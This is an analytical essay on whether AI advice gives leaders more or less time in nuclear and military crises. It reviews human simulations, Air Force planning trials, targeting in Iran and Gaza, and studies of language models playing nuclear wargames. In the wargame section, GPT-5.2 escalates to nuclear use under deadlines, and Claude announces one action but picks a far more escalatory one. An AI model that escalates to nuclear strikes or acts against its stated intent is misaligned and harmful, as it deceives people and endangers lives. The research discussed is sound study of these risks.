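Most players chose one of the strikes offered. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds of players launched nuclear weapons. The two statements are compatible if many of the remaining third responded in some other way or, like Borger, put off retaliation until they had proof. They may also cover different groups of players. Riles says the decision took seven or eight minutes instead of 15, which could refer to the time left on the countdown after the briefing or to a different version of the simulation.

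Neither account gives the number of players or how many chose each strike, and Weiner and Kütt do not appear to have published those figures elsewhere. The number of players matters because a two-thirds share would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points with 30 players and about 8 with 150. In a 2024 seminar announcement, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security called the work "an experiment and two controlled observations" but did not say what the experiment randomized. The public descriptions mention only one countdown, so the simulation seems to have had a fixed time limit. No AI takes part, so the simulation doesn't belong in the count of AI-aided experiments.

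According to the seminar announcement, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would choose rationally during an attack. Salisbury CND's *How would decision makers react in a nuclear crisis?* (2025), a notice for a lecture by Weiner, goes further and describes emotion and intuition as the main influences on the choice. The players' behavior may well support that, but we can't tell from it how much the shortage of time contributed. Weiner suspected that some people picked an option "just because they want to be over". If so, they stopped early because the situation was unpleasant, and a 30-minute countdown might not have kept them thinking any longer.

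The menu of options is another possible cause. Weiner tested it in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included not launching than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths switched to not launching. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted to refuse but had not thought of it during the crisis. In the Nuclear Biscuit, the officer puts only three strike options on the desk, so players have to think of not launching themselves.

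If players overlook restraint because they are rushed, a longer countdown should lead more of them to think of it. If they think the menu shows what a president is supposed to do, adding a fourth sheet that lists restraint as an option would change their choices a lot, while extra time would have little effect. Comparing four groups, with a short or long countdown and with or without the extra option, would distinguish these explanations. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want real decision materials to list "do not launch" and "pause and verify" in the same format as the strikes. That reform would be easy to make even if time turned out to matter more.

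Weiner and Kütt also had a partner, Global Zero, that campaigns against launch on warning. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner says the aims include raising awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy and studying behavior. An alarming simulation serves the first aim well. It may also be realistic, since an actual warning would be alarming, but a research team with no position on launch on warning could usefully repeat the study in a quieter room, with an adviser who arrives on time.

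### Recovering the time of the decision

For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the players' actions and the interviews that followed in a public archive, which was due to release them on December 1, 2025. The archive's description does not mention time stamps, but if the transcripts have them, anyone can work out when each player committed to a response.

Even without time stamps, the scripted lines might show roughly when a player gave an order. Suppose the general always speaks with 12 minutes and 44 seconds left, and an invented reminder always plays with 5 minutes left. An order that appears between these two lines must have been given in the nearly eight minutes between them, and further scripted lines would narrow that interval. The method fails for lines that depend on what the player does, such as the demand for guidance.

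The transcripts should also show the order in which players acted. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning and learned that nobody could be sure. A researcher could count how many players asked such a question before choosing a strike and how many asked nothing. The interviews might show how rushed the players felt.

Commitment times would show how long people take to make a launch decision without AI and whether the 15-minute limit constrained most players, but not whether an AI adviser would make the same players decide sooner.

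### One crisis played three times

AI does appear in a prototype that the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, tested at a workshop. According to *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), the players were members of the network's group for younger leaders, including military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups and went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times.

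In the first round, the groups had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion. The second round introduced AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. These continued in the third round, but before the groups deliberated, software warned them about points where bias could distort their thinking, without recommending a course of action. The players also had a decision-support tool with a dashboard that showed predictions and threat warnings, though Pogrebna and Paul do not say which rounds included it.

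The groups treated the tool's output as confirmation when it matched what they expected, and were more likely to set it aside than to examine it when it contradicted them. Few could identify a moment when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Treating the output as confirmation or setting it aside could both shorten a discussion, because either way the group sees no reason to look further. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have timed the discussions.

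Several groups imagined that an AI system's messages would set the pace of a meeting and draw attention to the newest one. The AI could then change how a group divides its discussion without changing the total length, a possibility that fits neither side of the dispute over whether AI gives leaders more time or less. A researcher could test this by giving every group the same assessment, some after two minutes and others after ten, and comparing which subjects they discuss and for how long.

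The players also discussed the fear of reacting too late. They thought leaders might escalate "just in case" and pass over options that would give them more time, because failing to answer a real attack seems worse than answering a false one. If so, a leader might not want to use four extra minutes provided by AI. But these were opinions about how real leaders behave, so they are weaker evidence than the players' observation that authority in their own groups shifted to whoever spoke with confidence.

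Because every group played the rounds in the same order, each comparison combines two effects:

*round two − round one = effect of the disruptive technologies + effect of playing the crisis again*

*round three − round two = effect of the bias warnings + effect of playing it a third time*

Misinformation would probably slow a group down, while familiarity with the crisis would probably speed it up. Two large effects could therefore cancel out, and even a stopwatch might have shown no change between the first two rounds. Varying the order would help, but players would still remember how the crisis unfolds, so the organizers would also need several scenarios of similar difficulty. The second round is also flawed as a test of AI advice because it mostly added tools for deceiving the players. A group that took longer might have been sorting real messages from fake ones.

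Pogrebna and Paul wanted to provoke reflection on how people and machines reinforce each other's errors, not to run a controlled test, and the players' comments serve that purpose. They don't report the number of participants, any time limits for moves, or decision times. They describe the first round as involving time pressure, but readers can't tell how much.

The workshop still meets the rule for counting experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions, so it raises the count from 13 to 14 and the number of unclear cases from four to five. The claim that most such experiments don't vary the time limit now holds if at least three of the five unclear cases kept it the same. The workshop very probably did, because Pogrebna and Paul describe what changed between rounds and do not mention the time allowed.

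### Realism and the number of games

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues that wargames are the right tool for studying AI advice in a nuclear crisis because they deal with problems that have no obvious right answer and let decisions build on one another over several turns. A wargame team that mobilizes its forces on an AI's advice must then respond to the adversary's reaction, perhaps with less time for the next decision, whereas a survey respondent chooses only once. That makes wargames the most natural place to look for the escalation spirals that Slovic and Lin fear.

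Players' inexperience with the task may also matter less than it seems. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic launch drill. Some presidents joined tabletop exercises, but more often they sent someone in their place. A policy professional seeing the three options for the first time may therefore be about as well practiced as a president, though a president would have experience of other crises and know the advisers.

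The main weakness is the small number of games. Rautenbach contrasts experimental wargames with traditional ones such as Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn policy against the idea that leaders could control escalation. Although one dramatic game can change officials' minds, it can't show whether a different group would have reached the same outcome. Rautenbach proposes simplifying the rules, changing one thing at a time, such as whether players have AI support, and playing the game dozens or hundreds of times.

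Hundreds may be the right order of magnitude, because members of a team influence one another and the team counts as a single observation. Suppose teams differ in their decision times with a standard deviation of four minutes, and a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-minute effect of AI. The number of teams needed in each condition is

*2 × (2.8 × 4 ÷ 2)² ≈ 63*

That makes 126 teams, or 756 people in teams of six. With ten teams in each condition, the researcher could reliably detect only effects of about five minutes or more, which is a third of the countdown in the Nuclear Biscuit. Testing whether the effect of AI differs by two minutes between a short and a long deadline would take about 500 teams.

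A solo simulation needs the same number of observations but only one person for each, so 126 players would be enough for the basic comparison. However, it leaves out the discussion among advisers, which is a large part of how governments decide. One compromise is to give a single real player scripted advisers, as in the Nuclear Biscuit. The advisers then behave the same way in every session, but they can't be persuaded or come up with new ideas.

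Facilitators also add variation to a live game. They decide when news arrives, answer unexpected questions and may extend a move for a team that is close to agreement. If they know which teams have AI, they might unintentionally give those teams less time because they expect them to need less. Written rules for extensions would reduce this risk, as would a timekeeper who doesn't know which teams have AI.

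Whyte's two crisis simulations have the comparison groups that the workshop and the Nuclear Biscuit lack, though their timing is unclear. The Nuclear Biscuit has a precise clock and could be adapted to include such groups. Some players would hear software assess the incoming missiles, and others would hear a human analyst give the same assessment word for word. Half of each group would have 15 minutes and the other half eight, and the program would record every question, every change of mind and the time of the order.

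## AI models given deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

AI models can play both sides of a simulated crisis as often as a researcher wants, whereas measuring the effect of a deadline with people would take hundreds of teams. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some without. The deadlines did not limit how long the models could think. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, went much further toward nuclear war in the games with deadlines. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadlines, but those games also had different scenarios and a different rule for deciding the winner.

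### How the games worked

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The more forceful action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points on the territory scale won the game.

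The models chose from 30 actions and saw only verbal descriptions of them. Payne gave each action a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. These are some of the steps:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Fight an all-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
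| 725 | Carry out several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a final warning |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

The values rank the actions but do not measure damage. A final warning scores 950 although it destroys nothing, while several nuclear strikes score 725.

Nine games had no stated deadline, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns. Payne announced and enforced these deadlines, awarding victory to whichever side held more territory when time ran out.

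| | No stated deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak | 175 | 900 |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself. A peak is the highest value a model reached in a game.)

Claude lost more often under deadlines but did not become noticeably more or less aggressive. Its median peak was about 850 both with and without deadlines.

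GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because of the simulation's accident rule. When a model chose an action worth 125 or more, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The simulation told only that model about the accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that it chose 1,000, but makes clear in the main text that only Gemini did so deliberately, and only once. Counting the actions GPT-5.2 chose in those two games, instead of the accidental ones, would lower its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

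### What else changed with the deadlines

The win rates are weak evidence because there were so few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits at least as lopsided as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still occur about 6 percent of the time. The two results also overlap, because Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Those games account for most of Claude's decline and also raised GPT-5.2's win rate.

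The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to attribute to chance. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

Besides chance, the scenarios could explain the results, because they differed between the games with and without deadlines. A Substack article about the study incorrectly says that only the deadline differed. The games without deadlines were about keeping allies' confidence or about a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with deadlines were about a race for minerals, an expected nuclear attack, a threat to overthrow the government and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that the different scenarios make it impossible to fully isolate the deadline's effect, but argues that each model behaved consistently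 enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

Some scenarios could have encouraged nuclear use apart from the deadline. Players expecting an attack read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and those facing overthrow read that "all options must be considered". In one game about an expected attack, GPT-5.2 chose its final nuclear warning on turn 5 of 15. Half of the 12 games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, so last-minute desperation can't explain everything that happened in them.

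The race for minerals is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because its description does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 in one of these games and 725 in the other. On the last turn against Claude, it was behind, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and chose a limited nuclear strike. It won the game. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when it expected a nuclear attack. Comparing rounds with and without a deadline is closer to a controlled test, but Payne does not say how many games the comparison involved.

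An enforced deadline changes what a player can gain by escalating, even when the scenario stays the same. Suppose a losing player has a 40 percent chance of winning if it launches a nuclear strike now. Holding back might give it a 50 percent chance with ten turns left, but means certain defeat on the last turn. A player that cares only about winning would wait with ten turns left and strike on the last turn, however long it had to think.

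A strike on the last turn is also safer in the game than in reality, because play stops before the opponent can retaliate. The same incentive existed on turn 40 of the games without a stated deadline. On turn 40 of one of those games, Claude announced an action worth 175 but chose one worth 850.

GPT-5.2's reasoning fits several of these explanations. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a passage from a game with a deadline, in which the model doubts that conventional force can win back territory and calls the nuclear risk "rational under existential stakes". The victory rule makes territory necessary and the scenario sets the existential stakes, so the passage doesn't show that the model was short of time.

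### A stated horizon and limited thinking time

Payne varied the number of turns the models were told they had left. A limit of 12 turns reduces the number of decisions in a game, but not the computation a model can do for each one. Language models do more computation by generating more text before they answer. In both sets of games, the models wrote an assessment and a forecast before choosing an action. They produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per player per turn.

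The deadline is part of the scenario and does not limit how long the model can take to answer. A model might write less when told that time is short. Comparing the length of its reasoning in the two sets of games would show whether it did, but Payne does not report that comparison. To limit a model's thinking directly, a researcher would have to cap its tokens or use a setting that makes it reason less.

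GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to examine its situation on turn 15 of the race for minerals as on turn 1, so Payne's results show how models respond to a stated deadline but provide little evidence about how models or people think when hurried.

### Simulations that changed other things

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which CSIS and the company Scale AI released in December 2026, is much larger but does not vary deadlines. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed country on how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country it advised and sometimes added two sentences, one describing a threat to the country's survival and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Every model had the same limit of 10,000 tokens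 for its reasoning and answer combined, so the benchmark also doesn't test how limiting a model's reasoning affects its answers.

The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent across the models. It averaged 31 percent when models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. When the added sentences mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's share rose by 4.2 percentage points. Its behavior changed much more in Payne's games, which suggests that alarming language alone may not explain that change. But each question in the benchmark was separate from the others, with no territory to win and no last turn.

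*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small wargame that points to another explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis lasting several turns. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

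League and Dawson did not vary a deadline, but their result is relevant to Payne's because an enforced deadline also gives players a clear goal, to hold more territory on a particular turn. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether goals explain why their results differ from Payne's. Their players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They want to test both differences with a few hundred runs of a single model, but their plan does not include a deadline.

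The closest thing to a controlled experiment varies the prompt's language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a nine-round conflict and asked each for one decision in the tenth and final round. Translating the prompt from English into Japanese cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 40 percent to zero in a scenario where its side was already winning. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs in every language and scenario, including when it was winning. This fits poorly with Payne's account of a model that holds back until it faces defeat. But the opponent could not retaliate, and every run took place in the last round, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have held back with more rounds to come.

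The benchmark, the Livermore wargame and Touchent's experiment all count as experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions, which raises the total from 14 to 17. The claim that most such experiments don't vary the time limit now holds if at least one of the five unclear cases kept it the same. But the three additions involve no human decisions. Of the 13 experiments with human participants, three varied the limit, five did not and five are unclear, so the claim holds for this group only if at least two of the unclear cases kept the limit the same.

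### Advice that depends on the deadline

Payne's result could still matter to a human decision-maker, because an AI adviser's recommendation may depend on the deadline in its prompt. A staff officer might add "the president has six minutes" to get a short answer, and receive a more aggressive recommendation. The president would see the recommendation but might never learn that the wording had affected it.

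A deadline could then influence the decision twice, by changing the advice and by making the person more likely to follow it. As an invented example, suppose a model recommends a strike in 10 percent of cases without a deadline in the prompt and in 30 percent with one. A leader follows that advice 40 percent of the time when unhurried and 60 percent when hurried, and never orders a strike unless the model recommends one. The deadline would raise the rate of strikes from 4 to 18 percent. In an experiment that gave both hurried and unhurried people the advice the model produces without a deadline, the rate would rise only from 4 to 6 percent.

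Touchent's design could be adapted to test whether a deadline changes a model's advice. Each run would use the same history, goal and consequences for waiting, and only the stated horizon would differ. Repeating the test with a lower token limit would show whether limiting the model's thinking also changes its advice.

The test would need about 200 runs per version, rather than the 30 that Touchent used, to detect a rise in strike recommendations from 10 to 20 percent. It would also need several scenarios to show that the effect wasn't peculiar to one. Repetition is important because models often give different answers to the same question. In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

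If the deadline changed the model's advice, the researcher could randomly assign military officers a long or short time to decide. Separately, the researcher could randomly assign them advice the model had written for a long or short deadline. The results would show how much of any increase in strikes came from the model's advice and how much from the officers' haste.

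## Timing data from military trials and operations

Armed forces buy AI largely to save time, so they have a reason to measure how long their staff take. In US Air Force trials, battle managers produced plans for simulated operations many times faster with AI than without it. Reports from the wars in Iran and Gaza give figures for real operations. Most of these figures measure how fast an organization produces plans or targets, and that rate can rise even if each person spends as long thinking as before.

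### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force held three DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials in Las Vegas in 2025. Software companies built planning tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each trial covered one step of the planning.

The first DASH sprint, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. American and Canadian battle managers went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force article, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and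 produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

Those ratios leave some time unexplained. Suppose, using invented figures, that people working alone made ten decisions at seven minutes each, or 70 minutes in all. If the teams with AI kept up with the software, they made 20 decisions at one minute each, or 20 minutes in all. Henley does not report whether they spent the other 50 minutes thinking about the next problem or waiting for it to arrive.

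The second trial, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Published speedups range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, as saying that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave the 16-fold figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. None of the accounts specifies when timing started and stopped, so Ohlund's figure may include steps that the eight seconds leave out.

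The eight seconds cover only the software's work, and someone still has to check the plans. Claude said that some contained subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan (an invented figure), checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three of their own. Checking only the best three would take six minutes.

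Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 0.6 seconds per option, so nobody could have weighed them all. Ohlund said the tools ranked their options. A battle manager with so little time would probably look only at the top few, so the ranking would largely determine which options were considered.

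In the third trial, that autumn, American, Canadian and British personnel planned whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and valid. The published accounts don't identify the judges or state whether they knew which plans came from software.

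Ohlund gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, allowed one hour for them, and put people under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, while the company with the best tool had reformatted the same material so that its software could read it. The experiment therefore compared the best of several well-prepared tools with people doing unfamiliar work, and experienced planners might do much better than 48 percent.

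Generating options is also only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If each of the other 12 also took 19 minutes (an invented figure), the whole process would last 247 minutes. Cutting option generation to one minute would shorten the process by only 7 percent.

In the first trial, the battle managers always worked without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not a sevenfold change. The Air Force has not published the number of participants or how much their times varied, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

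The three trials meet the rule for counting experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions, which raises the total from 17 to 20. They are the first of these experiments to report how long people took. No account of them mentions a second time limit. If there was none, at least 11 of the 20 experiments did not vary the limit, so the claim that most don't is correct even if all five unclear experiments did. Among the 16 experiments with human participants, the claim is correct only if at least one of those five kept the limit the same. A further trial followed in July 2026, but its published accounts give no times and mention no time limit. If it had a single limit or none, at least nine of 17 experiments with human participants would not have varied the limit, and the claim would be correct for that group too, even if all five unclear experiments varied it.

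### The Navy's trials after the Vincennes shootdown

The US Navy ran a better-controlled trial three decades earlier, though it measured whether officers acted on time, not how long they took to decide. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

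*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested a prototype display with eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. The display showed the recent movements of each aircraft or ship, ranked them by priority, and listed the evidence for and against treating one as a threat. Every team played two scenarios with the display and two without, in an order that varied between teams. The scenarios presented many ambiguous contacts in a short time.

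Teams using the display identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. The scores do not show whether they did so by recognizing the danger sooner and deliberating for just as long, or by deliberating less.

The teams' conversations are more direct evidence of how they used the time saved. Morrison and colleagues recorded all 32 runs and sorted the messages by content. They thought teams with the display might spend less time exchanging basic data and more discussing what a contact intended or what to do next. Teams did exchange less sensor data, but they didn't talk more about intentions or future actions. The officers may have used the quieter minutes to think or to study the display. Observers checked once a minute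 and saw them attending to the display in 66 percent of checks.

Officers thought the list of evidence for and against a threat helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they more often used the panels they could take in at a glance. This is a problem for designers of nuclear warning displays, because people in a hurry may skip the feature meant to protect against a hasty conclusion.

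The display mainly reorganized data that the ship already had, so the trial should not be counted as an AI experiment, but its design would suit one well. If the Air Force had varied the order of its runs and categorized what people said during them, it could have estimated how much of the speed-up came from the software and learned whether battle managers discussed the plans more or less with it.

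### Maven and 1,000 targets in a day

The best-known timing claims from a real war concern the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the system took minutes to bring information to senior commanders for decision, a process that used to take hours or days. These times don't include how long the commanders then took to decide.

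An earlier claim is that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Kahn and colleagues describe an Army unit, the 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. That staffing ratio is also about 100, which suggests that the saving was in hours of labor per target. Labor can fall by 99 percent while elapsed time stays the same, for example if 20 people do in one hour a job that once took 2,000 people an hour.

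Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Dividing the minutes in a day by the number of targets gives

*1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 1.44 minutes per target*

The figure of 1.44 minutes is the average gap between one target and the next, so it measures throughput, not how long people thought about each target. If several teams review targets at once, the time available for each target is the gap multiplied by the number of teams. It is longer still if some of the work took place before the war.

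| Review teams (invented) | All 1,000 targets reviewed that day | 600 targets reviewed earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3 hours |

The 1,000 strikes are compatible with anything from about a minute to several hours of review per target. The strike rate limits review time only where the same person or team has to review every target. If one commander approved all 1,000 targets one at a time, working 24 hours without sleep, the average review could not exceed 1.44 minutes. But commanders can delegate approvals or consider targets in groups, and the published figures do not show how many targets they approved individually.

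The time spent on each target can also vary widely around the average. Fifty teams with an average of 72 minutes per target might spend five hours on a command bunker near a hospital and ten minutes on an isolated radar. To measure how long people deliberated, researchers would need to record when a reviewer opened each target's file, what they consulted and when they approved or rejected the target.

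### The dispute over Israeli review times

Accounts of Israel's bombing of Gaza after October 2023 include a disputed estimate of review time per target. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli sources. One source described normally spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants, mainly to check that the target was male. Another account described target production rising from 50 a year to 100 a day. The sources also complained that superiors put pressure on staff and judged them by how many targets they generated.

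Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They raise this only in a footnote and give no other figure for how long a review took.

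Both accounts could be partly true if different people reviewed the same target. An officer might spend 20 seconds confirming Lavender's identification before someone else considered the building, the weapon and the likely civilian deaths. The 20 seconds would then cover only one step of the review, but if nobody else examined the target seriously, they would be nearly all the human deliberation. The source's figure is also a personal estimate, and neither side has offered logs that would show how typical it was.

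Producing 100 targets a day would not in itself require 20-second reviews, since ten reviewers working eight hours each could spend 48 minutes on each target. If reviewers spent only 20 seconds, there would have to be another cause, perhaps a lack of reviewers, a much larger number of suspects, or superiors who rewarded speed. The dispute is therefore partly about what commanders required of their staff, which could have been different with the same software.

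### Inherent and induced time scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues use these cases to separate two sources of time pressure. The pressure is inherent when the situation imposes it, as when a missile will land in less than 30 minutes. It is induced when an organization expects people to keep pace with a machine, which they argue happened in Gaza. One test is whether a commander could relieve the pressure by telling people to take longer.

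They doubt that AI would do much to relieve inherent scarcity in a nuclear warning, because people would have to check its answer. A system that is highly accurate on average can still be wrong about the alarm at hand. It may make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. The gain for the president is then

*net time gained = time saved in assessment − extra time spent checking the AI*

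If AI cut four minutes from the assessment of an attack but needed five minutes of extra checking, the president would have one minute less to decide. The warning crew already has to wait for confirmation from a second sensor, so only checking beyond that would reduce the president's time. Some of the extra checking might also happen while the conference call is being set up, which would take no time from the president. Amoroso and colleagues report no measurements of checking time, and the Air Force has published none from its trials, so it is unclear whether the extra checking would take more time than AI saves.

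The other cases are less clear-cut than Gaza and nuclear warning. The Navy scenarios simulated an inherent scarcity of time, because the aircraft kept approaching while the officers decided. In the third Air Force trial, the organizers created the pressure by setting a one-hour limit and urging people on, to imitate a real battle. In the Iran campaign, a mobile launcher about to fire would have set an inherent deadline, unlike a fixed building. American and Israeli commanders chose when to start the campaign and could have struck fixed targets more slowly, though they may have feared that this would give Iran time to hide its weapons or hit back.

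A nuclear warning could involve both inherent and induced time scarcity. Software that reached a fast verdict could relieve the inherent scarcity, but it would also induce some if that verdict added to the pressure that Blair called jamming.

In the military cases, there is more evidence that people used the time they saved to increase output than to think longer. The Air Force tools produced more options and answered more problems. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. The 18th Airborne Corps used the time it saved to do the work with fewer people, which also leaves each person no more time to think. However, output and staffing are easier to measure than thought, so the record may understate how much of the saved time went into thinking.

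Some participants in the Air Force trials expected to gain time for thought. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force told Henley that AI could free people to concentrate on "the human aspects of warfare". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a researcher on the July 2026 trial as saying that well-designed teams of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. The researchers analyzed workload data, but the article gives no figures. Even a measured fall in workload would not show whether commanders let their staff use the spare capacity to think or gave them more targets.

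Military plans may give people a smaller role in decisions. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a computer that makes recommendations and puts them in order, after which the human "will then just make some final decisions". In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that when agents delegate work to one another, operators have less time to intervene before an error takes effect. They infer this from how such systems work and have not timed any operators.

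The US Army may produce more direct evidence. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype that simulates a small unit's plan and is meant to suggest better ones within six hours, roughly the time squads and platoons have for planning. Corbett has tested parts of the software but has not yet run a planned in-person study of how much time and mental effort it demands of leaders. If the study also records what leaders do after the results arrive, it could show whether they spend the remaining hours reconsidering the plan or issue their orders sooner.
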